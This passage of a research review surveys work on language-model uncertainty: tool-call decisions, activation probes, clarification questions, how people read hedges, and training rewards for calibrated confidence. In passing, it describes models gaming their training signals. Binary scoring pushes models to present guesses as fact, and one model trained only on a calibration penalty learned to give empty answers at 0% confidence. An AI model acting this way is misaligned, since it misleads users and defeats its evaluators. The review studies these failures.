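In seven of the eight cases, the model's own choices matched its needs less often than a fixed rule would have. Qwen3-8B greatly overused the calculator but slightly underused the search engine, so a general instruction to use tools more, or less, wouldn't fix both errors.

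Under this strict definition, a problem needs a tool if the model fails it even once in ten tries. A model with a 93% chance of solving a problem will do so about half the time, so many problems that count as needing a tool are ones the model usually gets right. The definition also leaves out the cost of the tool and whether it would help, which are the other two terms in the value of information. A calculator costs little to use and is nearly always right, so using it for every sum may be sensible. A search about a popular misconception may not help, because it could return the misconception.

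Unnecessary tool calls can also lower accuracy. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) split school mathematics problems into those a model solved on at least half of eight tries without tools and those it didn't. With tools available, accuracy on the easier group fell from 98% to 86% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 99% to 95% for GPT-5.2. Some of this drop is probably chance, because the same tries without tools were used to sort the problems and set the baseline, and lucky results tend not to repeat. But Gemini 3 Pro's drop is hard to explain by chance alone.

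The models also barely adjusted their tool use to their own ability. Six leading models averaged 0.53 tool calls per problem on the easier group and 0.58 on the harder one. Claude Haiku 4.5 called tools more often on the problems it could already solve.

### Reading need from internal activations

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that models have the information they need to decide when to call a tool but fail to use it. Their test, When2Tool, has 15 kinds of single-step task and three kinds that require a chain of tool calls. The tasks cover calculation, factual knowledge and tracing procedures such as computer code, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask for a fact about an invented place, which the model can find only by looking it up.

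Six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters called tools freely. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced their calls, but often eliminated useful ones too. Qwen3-14B's calls on the 2,250 single-step test tasks fell from 2,211 to 1,020, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 77%.

Sun and colleagues then built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They worked in four steps:

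1. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools, and marked a tool as necessary wherever it failed.
2. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the model needs a tool.
4. They tested the probe on the 2,250 new tasks.

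The probe's AUROC for predicting which tasks the model would fail without tools was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model.

They also used the probe to control the model. If the probability was below a threshold, they started the model's reply with a sentence saying that the model could solve the task directly. Otherwise, they started it with a sentence saying that the model needed a tool. Averaged over the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.2.

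### Whether the models "already know"

A high AUROC doesn't show that the model has assessed itself, because the probe may simply be reading how hard the item looks.

When a model multiplies, its activations could record how many digits the numbers have, because it needs that to read the problem. A probe trained on 900 graded results can learn from those activations that the model usually fails with long numbers, even if the model itself has not linked long numbers to failure.

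When2Tool makes such shortcuts easy because its difficulty levels are far apart. Qwen3-14B solved 78% of the easy tasks without tools, 58% of the medium ones and 15% of the hard ones. A classifier that used only a task's level would have an AUROC of about 0.78 for this model. The probe reached 0.96, so it must use more than the level, and it also did well within each level.

The extra information could still be about the task. The hard level includes facts about invented places, which no model can know, and questions such as whether 104,729 is prime, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. A probe that recognised the type of task could tell these apart without any information about the particular model.

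Sun and colleagues ran several checks, which leave the question open:

- They trained a second probe for Qwen3-4B to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own failures. At about 0.46 calls per task, the original probe led to 84.8% accuracy and the difficulty probe to 82.2%. The model's own results therefore added something, but not much. The difficulty probe also had only 600 training examples, because it left out the medium tasks, so the comparison isn't quite fair to it.
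- They trained a probe on three of the five kinds of task in each category and found that it worked almost as well. But they tested it on all five, so the results mix familiar tasks with new ones.
- They applied Qwen3-4B's probe to six sets of ordinary search questions without retraining. Its AUROC fell from 0.95 to between 0.67 and 0.80, which suggests that part of what it had learned was specific to When2Tool.

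They acknowledge that the difficulty comparison doesn't show that the probe is independent of surface cues. A more direct check would be to predict one model's failures from another model's activations, as Ashuach and colleagues did for factual questions. If Llama's activations predicted Qwen's need for tools as well as Qwen's own did, the probe would be measuring a property of the task.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes, and their results fit this concern. The probes worked well on arithmetic, where longer expressions are usually harder, and less well on TruthfulQA, where the wording gives little indication of difficulty. The researchers nevertheless describe a "knowing-doing gap", because in most mismatches the probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed and the model acted otherwise. That comparison favours the probe, since it was trained on the model's labelled failures.

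They trained another probe to predict whether the model would call a tool, and compared the direction it used in the model's activations with the direction used by the probe that predicted need. In the last layers, just before the model starts its reply, the two directions were nearly at right angles. The signal that predicts need at that point seems to have little influence on whether the model calls a tool.

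The probes are useful even if they only measure difficulty. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call when the probe predicted the model needed one and blocked it otherwise. On questions the probe hadn't seen, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on factual questions. Unlike the stated confidence in the expert experiment, the probe did better than a fixed rule, since never using a tool would give mismatches of roughly 14% and 26%.

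Stated confidence also did reasonably well in When2Tool. When the software used Qwen3-4B's stated confidence instead of the probe, the model was right on 82.4% of tasks with an average of 0.52 tool calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.46 for the probe. But so many of the stated values were tied that three of the five thresholds produced identical results, which would have left few settings to choose from for someone with a fixed limit on tool calls.

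### Asking the user what they meant

When a request is unclear, a model's chance of success depends on something only the user knows. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to separate this uncertainty from other doubts by having the agent report two numbers at every step. Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the goal is fully specified, to 1, when critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's confidence that its next action will bring it closer to the goal. The prompt required the agent to ask for clarification if request uncertainty reached 0.5.

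Matsnev tested five models in two simulated environments, an online shop and a household where the agent moves objects by text commands. Matsnev made half the tasks incomplete. Shop tasks lost details such as colour or material, and household tasks lost either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full version and carried on.

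The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's requests for clarification that concerned incomplete tasks) with recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares agents that gave a single confidence number with agents that gave both numbers. The single-number agents could also ask for clarification. Each result comes from about 100 tasks.

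| Model | Shop, F1 | Household, F1 | Shop tasks completed | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.37 → 0.64 | 24.5% → 13.6% | 36.2% → 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-exp | 0.12 → 0.61 | 0.77 → 0.72 | 7.0% → 8.0% | 54.0% → 22.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 → 0.76 | 0.09 → 0.67 | 11.2% → 19.0% | 64.7% → 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 → 0.51 | 0.43 → 0.64 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.9% → 20.6% |
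| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.72 | 2.3% → 4.4% | 27.1% → 28.4% |

F1 rose in nine of the ten comparisons, often by a lot. But an agent that asked for clarification on every task would score an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Only GLM-4.7 clearly beat that score in the shop, and only DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did in the household.

Accuracy, the share of tasks on which the agent correctly asked or correctly didn't, is more informative, because an agent that always asks scores only 50%. In the household, all five models were 62% to 76% accurate with two numbers, so they could tell incomplete requests from complete ones to some extent. In the shop, accuracy ranged from 21% to 72%. GPT-OSS did much worse than chance there, asking about roughly a quarter of the incomplete requests and four-fifths of the complete ones.

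It's also unclear whether separating the two numbers caused the improvement. The new prompt included instructions to be meticulous, to consider whether a real user would accept any option, and to ask whenever the agent's uncertainty passed the threshold. The single-number prompt only included an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. Matsnev didn't test an agent with the stronger instructions and a single number, which might have done just as well.

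Better questions didn't lead to more completed tasks. In the shop, the five models completed an average of 10.0% of tasks with one number and 10.3% with two. In the household, the average fell from 41.2% to 37.3%. Across all five of Matsnev's benchmarks, including three without deliberately incomplete tasks, the average fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev suggests that agents spent so much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete that they neglected the task. In the cases Matsnev read, the agent often wrote a long assessment of the request and only a perfunctory reason for its action.

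These environments had no stated penalty for asking questions, and the simulated user always gave a complete answer. Real users get annoyed, give vague replies or leave. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent notices a missing detail, but not whether it can judge if the detail is worth interrupting the user for.

### Choosing which question to ask

Once an agent has decided to ask, it can use the same reasoning to choose a question. *InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a system that does this with a program outside the language model. Given a patient with a sore throat and a cough, the system retrieves medical documents and builds a network linking possible diagnoses, such as allergy, flu and COVID, to symptoms. For each symptom it hasn't asked about, it calculates how much each possible reply would change its uncertainty about the diagnosis, weighted by how likely that reply is. It then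 asks about the symptom expected to reduce its uncertainty most, perhaps loss of smell. It stops when one diagnosis is probable enough, or abstains if it runs out of turns.

The system was more accurate than the alternatives and asked fewer questions when tested on medical and legal exam problems with some of the facts withheld. Its rule for choosing questions is close to, but not the same as, the value of information, because a reply can reduce uncertainty without improving a decision. For example, if two strains of flu call for the same treatment, a question that tells them apart may remove a lot of uncertainty without helping the patient.

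## Whether stated uncertainty helps the people who read it

In most conversations with a chatbot, the reader has to decide what to do with a hedged answer. In the first example, withholding the answers that Model A hedged on raised its score from 40 points to 58. But if a reader takes "I am not sure" to mean "probably right" and uses every answer, the score stays at 40, however well the hedges predict errors.

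Stated uncertainty helps readers only if it improves their decisions. It can also change how much they trust an answer and whether they check it, and researchers often measure these effects because they are easier to measure. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice to act on advice. Lower trust is useful only if readers mainly distrust wrong answers, and checking is useful only if it leads to a better decision.

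### What readers take a hedge to mean

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) measured how people interpret hedges in seven languages. GPT-5 mini wrote 80 short answers in each language, with wording that ranged from very doubtful to certain. Up to ten native speakers per language then judged how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was to be right, giving a lowest and a highest probability.

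The average English reader's range for a single answer was 23 percentage points wide, and the average Hindi reader's was 29. For about 11% of the answers, readers split into groups whose ranges didn't overlap. English readers split this way over "I guess d", and Japanese readers did so on a quarter of the Japanese answers.

Japanese readers saw less certainty in confident answers than readers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi readers saw more certainty in the most doubtful answers. The sentences differed between languages, so the wording may explain some of these differences. The study probably understates disagreement, because the researchers excluded people whose ratings of clearly confident or clearly doubtful answers were far from what the researchers expected.

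### What readers miss

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' internal confidence, computed from token probabilities, with the confidence that readers inferred from the models' text in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

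In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read versions the researchers had asked the model to write as if it were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths. The table shows AUROC, with expected calibration error in brackets.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
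|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.10) | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.69 (0.15) |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.29) | 0.65 (0.23) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 (0.14) | 0.59 (0.17) | 0.69 (0.11) |

People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities distinguished them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

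Readers were much less confident when the model said "I am not sure" than when it said "I am somewhat sure", and much less confident with "I am somewhat sure" than with "I am sure". Their confidence also rose with length. It was highest with long explanations (medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), lower with short ones (24 to 34 words), and lowest with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words didn't help readers spot errors, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people who don't know the subject may be especially open to this influence.

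The last column of the table comes from a simulation. In the second experiment, each question appeared with all three levels of certainty, shown to different people. The researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' AUROC was 0.65 and their calibration error was 0.20, which is worse than with the best cut-offs but still better than with ordinary explanations.

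### Doubt without a better answer

In the multiple-choice groups, participants also chose an answer themselves after reading the model's. Their choices were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence, even though they were better at judging which of the model's answers to doubt. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

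We should expect this from people who don't know the subject. Suppose a model picks option B and correctly conveys that B has only a 40% chance of being right. Such a reader can only split the other 60% evenly among the three remaining options, at 20% each, so B is still her best choice. Her doubt is accurate but doesn't change her answer. It would help if she could skip the question, look up the answer or ask someone who knows, but she has to choose one of the four options.

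### Showing doubt by the word, the step or the answer

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All the participants had at least an undergraduate degree, and none had a medical job. They all saw the same AI answers, four right and four wrong, and could check them by following links in the answers or searching the web before deciding.

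The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first had no uncertainty information. The second shaded words in red according to their token probabilities. The third broke the answer into a diagram of arguments for and against, each with a percentage. The fourth showed a single bar for the whole answer.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | Answered correctly |
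|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Single words | 73% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The displays for reasoning steps and whole answers did make participants less confident in their own answers. A study that measured only this confidence might have reported the drop as a success, since it could look like healthy caution. Participants' confidence in the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups.

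Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often both when it was right (89%, up from 83%) and when it was wrong (57%, up from 52%), so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The reasoning-step display reduced checking the most. Without any uncertainty display, people clicked a link on 56% of the questions and searched the web on 34%. With the reasoning-step display, they did so on 32% and 25%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because the paper also gives much lower click rates for this group, of 12% and 20% depending on whether the AI was right. The other two displays didn't significantly reduce checking.

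Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people treat the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. But the diagram may have cut mostly unnecessary searches, since people who had it searched on 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong, while the group without a display showed no significant difference. A significant difference in one group and not in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ, and the better-aimed searches didn't produce more right answers. One participant who reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident got only half the questions right.

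Uncertainty displays may still help people. With groups of 48, the study could easily have missed a change of a few points in accuracy. The researchers also deliberately didn't select answers with good uncertainty estimates, so participants may have been right to ignore the estimates. And each display used a different combination of estimate and graphics, so it is hard to attribute the differences between displays to the level of detail alone.

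The way uncertainty is displayed can also make checking more efficient. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a tool that grouped the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranked them, and suggested how to respond to each. People checked answers more efficiently with this tool than with plain confidence cues, and found the work less demanding. Both versions showed uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't show whether either was better than showing none.

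### Hedges in the right places

Researchers can study how readers use hedges separately from how good the hedges are by adding hedges to answers already known to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, did this in a puzzle game with 210 people. In recorded games, a person had described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 had picked one of 24 pieces to match. Participants took the describer's role, usually without seeing the piece, and accepted the model's move or challenged it by undoing it, asking for an explanation or giving a clearer instruction.

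The table shows the results for the four groups that couldn't see the piece. The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates and the share of moves that were right, about 36%. It counts accepting a right move or challenging a wrong one as a good decision.

| What participants read | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
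| Message and description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped a good deal, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with the request. Adding hedges to wrong moves then cut their acceptance by another 21 points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

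The hedges in the last row were based on the model's stated probabilities for the 24 pieces, and they were barely better than random. About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. People still took the hedges seriously, and their acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when the move was hedged. Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good. The results point in that direction, but the overall differences in acceptance between this group and the group given only descriptions weren't statistically significant.

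Readers in this experiment acted on hedges, so they were not the main obstacle. The results depended on where the hedges appeared. Hedges that models write unprompted may not be much better placed. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of wrong answers carried no hedge and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

On the puzzles, someone who challenged every move without reading anything would make good decisions 64% of the time, and even hedges placed using the answer key beat that by only 3 points. This comparison treats a needless challenge as being as bad as an accepted error. If needless challenges did little harm, challenging every move would do best, and if they did more harm, the hedges would be more useful. The participants also had less reason to be careful than a real partner would, because their choices had no effect on the recorded games.

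### Doctors with an AI adviser

Unlike the exam-takers, professionals often know enough to replace a bad answer with a good one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 test questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with cited sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

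The researchers used two measures of reliance, each restricted to cases where the advice could change the outcome:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always copies the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it gets the reverse. The doctors scored 64% on AI reliance and 65% on self-reliance, so they used some judgement about when to switch.

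Citations seemed to make doctors more likely to adopt the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When doctors thought at least one source supported the answer, they adopted right advice in 77% of cases, compared with 34% when they saw no support. They resisted wrong advice in 8 of 23 cases when they saw support and in 23 of 25 when they didn't. Stating high confidence in a wrong answer could plausibly have the same effect, though the study didn't test this. The study also doesn't show that the citations caused doctors to switch answers. A doctor who already finds a wrong answer persuasive may be more likely both to see support in its sources and to adopt it.

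Randomised trials with doctors have mostly tested whether having an AI helps, rather than whether its stated uncertainty does. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) compared doctors who had internet resources with doctors who also had an AI called RaDaR. It measured how often the doctors were right and how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compared 53 participants who had an AI with 44 who didn't. If the doctors with AI do better in such a trial, the AI's answers alone could explain the improvement, even if it also expressed uncertainty.

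A trial that isolates the effect of uncertainty statements has to give two groups the same AI answers and show the statements to only one of them. The medical-question and puzzle experiments did this, but their participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. A trial with professionals could add a third group that sees the same number of statements, attached to answers at random. If that group improved as much as the group that saw the real statements, the benefit would come from general caution, and a fixed warning to double-check every answer might work just as well.

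## Training models to state and use their uncertainty

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing when it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a large part of why models still present guesses as fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

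"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, but a reply that admits ignorance may still score lower than a passable one that contains made-up facts.

Pretraining, as well as scoring, leads models to hallucinate. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that the model will make up at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Later training could teach it to abstain on these questions, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

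Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to include a confidence threshold in their instructions and penalize wrong answers accordingly. They think new hallucination tests would have little effect while the benchmarks that companies compete on still reward guessing. Stating the threshold matters because one model can then adjust to it and perform best at every threshold, without having to settle on a single level of caution in advance.

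The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but a survey of benchmarks can't show how much their scoring affects the way companies train models. Training experiments provide more direct evidence, because the usual reward for reasoning models has the same form as the benchmarks' scoring.

### A reward for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries each question many times, and training makes the kinds of reply that earned a higher reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted its squared error:

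reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, its average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating 90% and 0.20 for stating 100%.

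Because *p*² rises with *p*, the reward also favors correct answers. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it earns nothing under the full reward, while an honest attempt earns *p*². If the reward were only the negative squared error, the deliberately wrong answer would still earn zero, but an honest attempt would earn less, −*p*(1 − *p*). Damani and colleagues trained a model that way, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy.

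The choice of penalty also matters. With the logarithmic score, another penalty that favors honest confidence, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so deliberate failure would again get a higher reward. In a toy task of predicting random draws from five options, a model trained with this score gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while one trained with squared error made genuine predictions and was right 34% of the time. On real questions, training with the logarithmic score didn't cause this collapse, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with squared error.

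A model that earns *p*² gains little by improving a poor answer. Raising its chance of being right from 0% to 10% earns an extra 0.01, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. This could slow progress on hard questions, though the experiments showed little loss of accuracy.

### Results on trained and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table shows accuracy, with AUROC and expected calibration error in brackets.

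| Training | HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% (0.54, 0.53) | 53.3% (0.54, 0.40) |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% (0.50, 0.37) | 53.9% (0.50, 0.46) |
| Same, with a separate model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% (0.66, 0.07) | 53.9% (0.58, 0.24) |
| Reward with calibration term | 62.1% (0.69, 0.03) | 56.2% (0.68, 0.21) |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Its calibration error was 0.37, exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would get by always saying 100%. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument, although the ordinary reward did not score stated confidence and so did not train the model to state it well.

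The calibration term corrected the overall level of confidence more than it improved the model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It lowered the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21, but a constant confidence of 62% would have scored 0.24. The pattern is clearer in OLMo 2, another small model, whose calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.38 with the ordinary reward and 0.09 with the new one, while its AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58.

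Calibration was harder on unfamiliar questions, where the average error of 0.21 is still large. Damani and colleagues also note that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Results varied between question sets. On one set of common-sense questions, the model trained only on right answers looked well calibrated because it was always 85% to 100% confident and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

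Changing the reward improved calibration more than having the model write about its uncertainty. The model trained with the ordinary reward had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, which fell only to 0.34 when it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 without writing an analysis.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Accuracy on mathematics was almost unchanged (72.7% compared with 72.9%), and calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. The separate judge was better at spotting errors on these problems (AUROC 0.78 compared with 0.67). Training the model first on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis raised its AUROC to 0.78 as well, but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar questions to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number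 in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Whether trained confidence transfers

A model that learns to rate its confidence might not be able to use what it learned in a different kind of judgement. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* by training GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the other, it chose which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

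One study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. To make the examples, the researchers had the model answer each question several times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They then checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If answers that came up 90% of the time were right 80% of the time, the model learned to state about 80% confidence on such questions.

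The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's confidence ratings on three unfamiliar subjects after training, with calibration error in brackets.

| Test questions | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 (0.10) | 0.73 (0.18) | 0.63 (0.13) | 0.76 (0.13) |
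| Medicine | 0.71 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.18) | 0.69 (0.27) | 0.79 (0.15) |
| Law | 0.58 (0.33) | 0.63 (0.20) | 0.58 (0.27) | 0.66 (0.15) |

Training the model to rate its confidence carried over fairly well to new subjects, but training it to compare questions did not improve the AUROC of its ratings. Steyvers and colleagues report that training on ratings did not improve comparisons either, and conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Their figures are a little less clear-cut, because after training on ratings, GPT-4.1 mini's score for choosing which of two medical questions it would answer correctly rose significantly, from 0.66 to 0.74.

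Training on both tasks worked best for ratings in both models. It also improved GPT-4.1 mini's comparisons, but not Llama's. None of the training made the models' answers more accurate, so improved accuracy can't explain the higher AUROCs.

The rise in calibration error on common misconceptions wasn't statistically significant, but the training method might lead us to expect one, because the training targets depended on how consistently the model answered. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time.

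### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Some training aims mainly to make stated confidence faithful to the model's internal uncertainty. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, added a second layer of self-assessment to this training. The model states its confidence, then predicts how faithful those statements were. The method has seven steps:

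1. The model answers a large set of factual questions, hedges where it is unsure, and scores from 0 to 100 how well its hedges match its internal confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest.
2. During training, the model writes several replies to each question, with a confidence after every sentence.
3. The software estimates the model's internal confidence in each sentence from the agreement among its replies.
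4. It calculates the share of sentences in each reply whose stated confidence is close to that estimate. This share, *F*, is the reply's faithfulness.
5. The model predicts *F* for its own reply. If it predicts *G*, the accuracy of its prediction is *Z* = 1 − (*G* − *F*)².
6. The software rewards each reply for faithfulness, and also for correctness, calibration and format. If a reply is more faithful than the average for that question, the software multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 1 + *Z*.
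7. After training, another language model replaces the numbers with hedges such as "probably", in a style that suits the reader.

Suppose three of the four sentences in a reply have faithful confidence, so *F* is 0.75, which is above average. If the model predicts an *F* of 0.70, *Z* is almost 1 and the reply's faithfulness advantage nearly doubles. If it predicts 0, *Z* is 0.44 and the advantage grows by only 44%. The model therefore learns most from faithful replies that it also predicted would be faithful.

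The table shows averages over ten question sets, before the model's numerical confidence scores are converted into words. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and the Brier score measures how well the model's internal confidence matches its accuracy.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
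| Llama 3.1 8B, full method | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the self-prediction | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The self-prediction helped most on unfamiliar questions. It raised Qwen's faithfulness from 0.75 to 0.85 on the kind of question used in training, and from 0.20 to 0.82 on a hallucination-detection test. After the rewriting step, both models still scored above 0.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with special prompts to encourage faithful hedging.

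Better self-assessment may not have caused these gains. The multiplier also gives faithfulness more weight relative to the other rewards, and the version without self-prediction had no multiplier. Comparing against a version with a fixed multiplier of about the same average size would separate the two explanations.

The full method made Llama's statements more faithful than the simpler version did, but Llama's internal confidence matched its accuracy less well, with a Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.20.

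### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

Researchers could try to avoid this problem by training models directly to predict whether their answers are right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten small open models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, then examined what the models had learned to predict. Their study is the best evidence so far on what this kind of training teaches.

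The questions were multiple-choice, in science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The researchers could therefore read off the probability that a model gave to each option, and they used two numbers from these probabilities. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

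consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities and *M* is the number of options. It is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random.

Researchers trained each model, together with a probe on its final layer, to predict its accuracy on a question before answering. They kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training set and tested the models on those. Before training, the models' written percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of this gain may come from switching from written percentages to a probe. The trained copies of the models could also no longer answer questions, so the method does not yet produce a chatbot that states its confidence as it answers.

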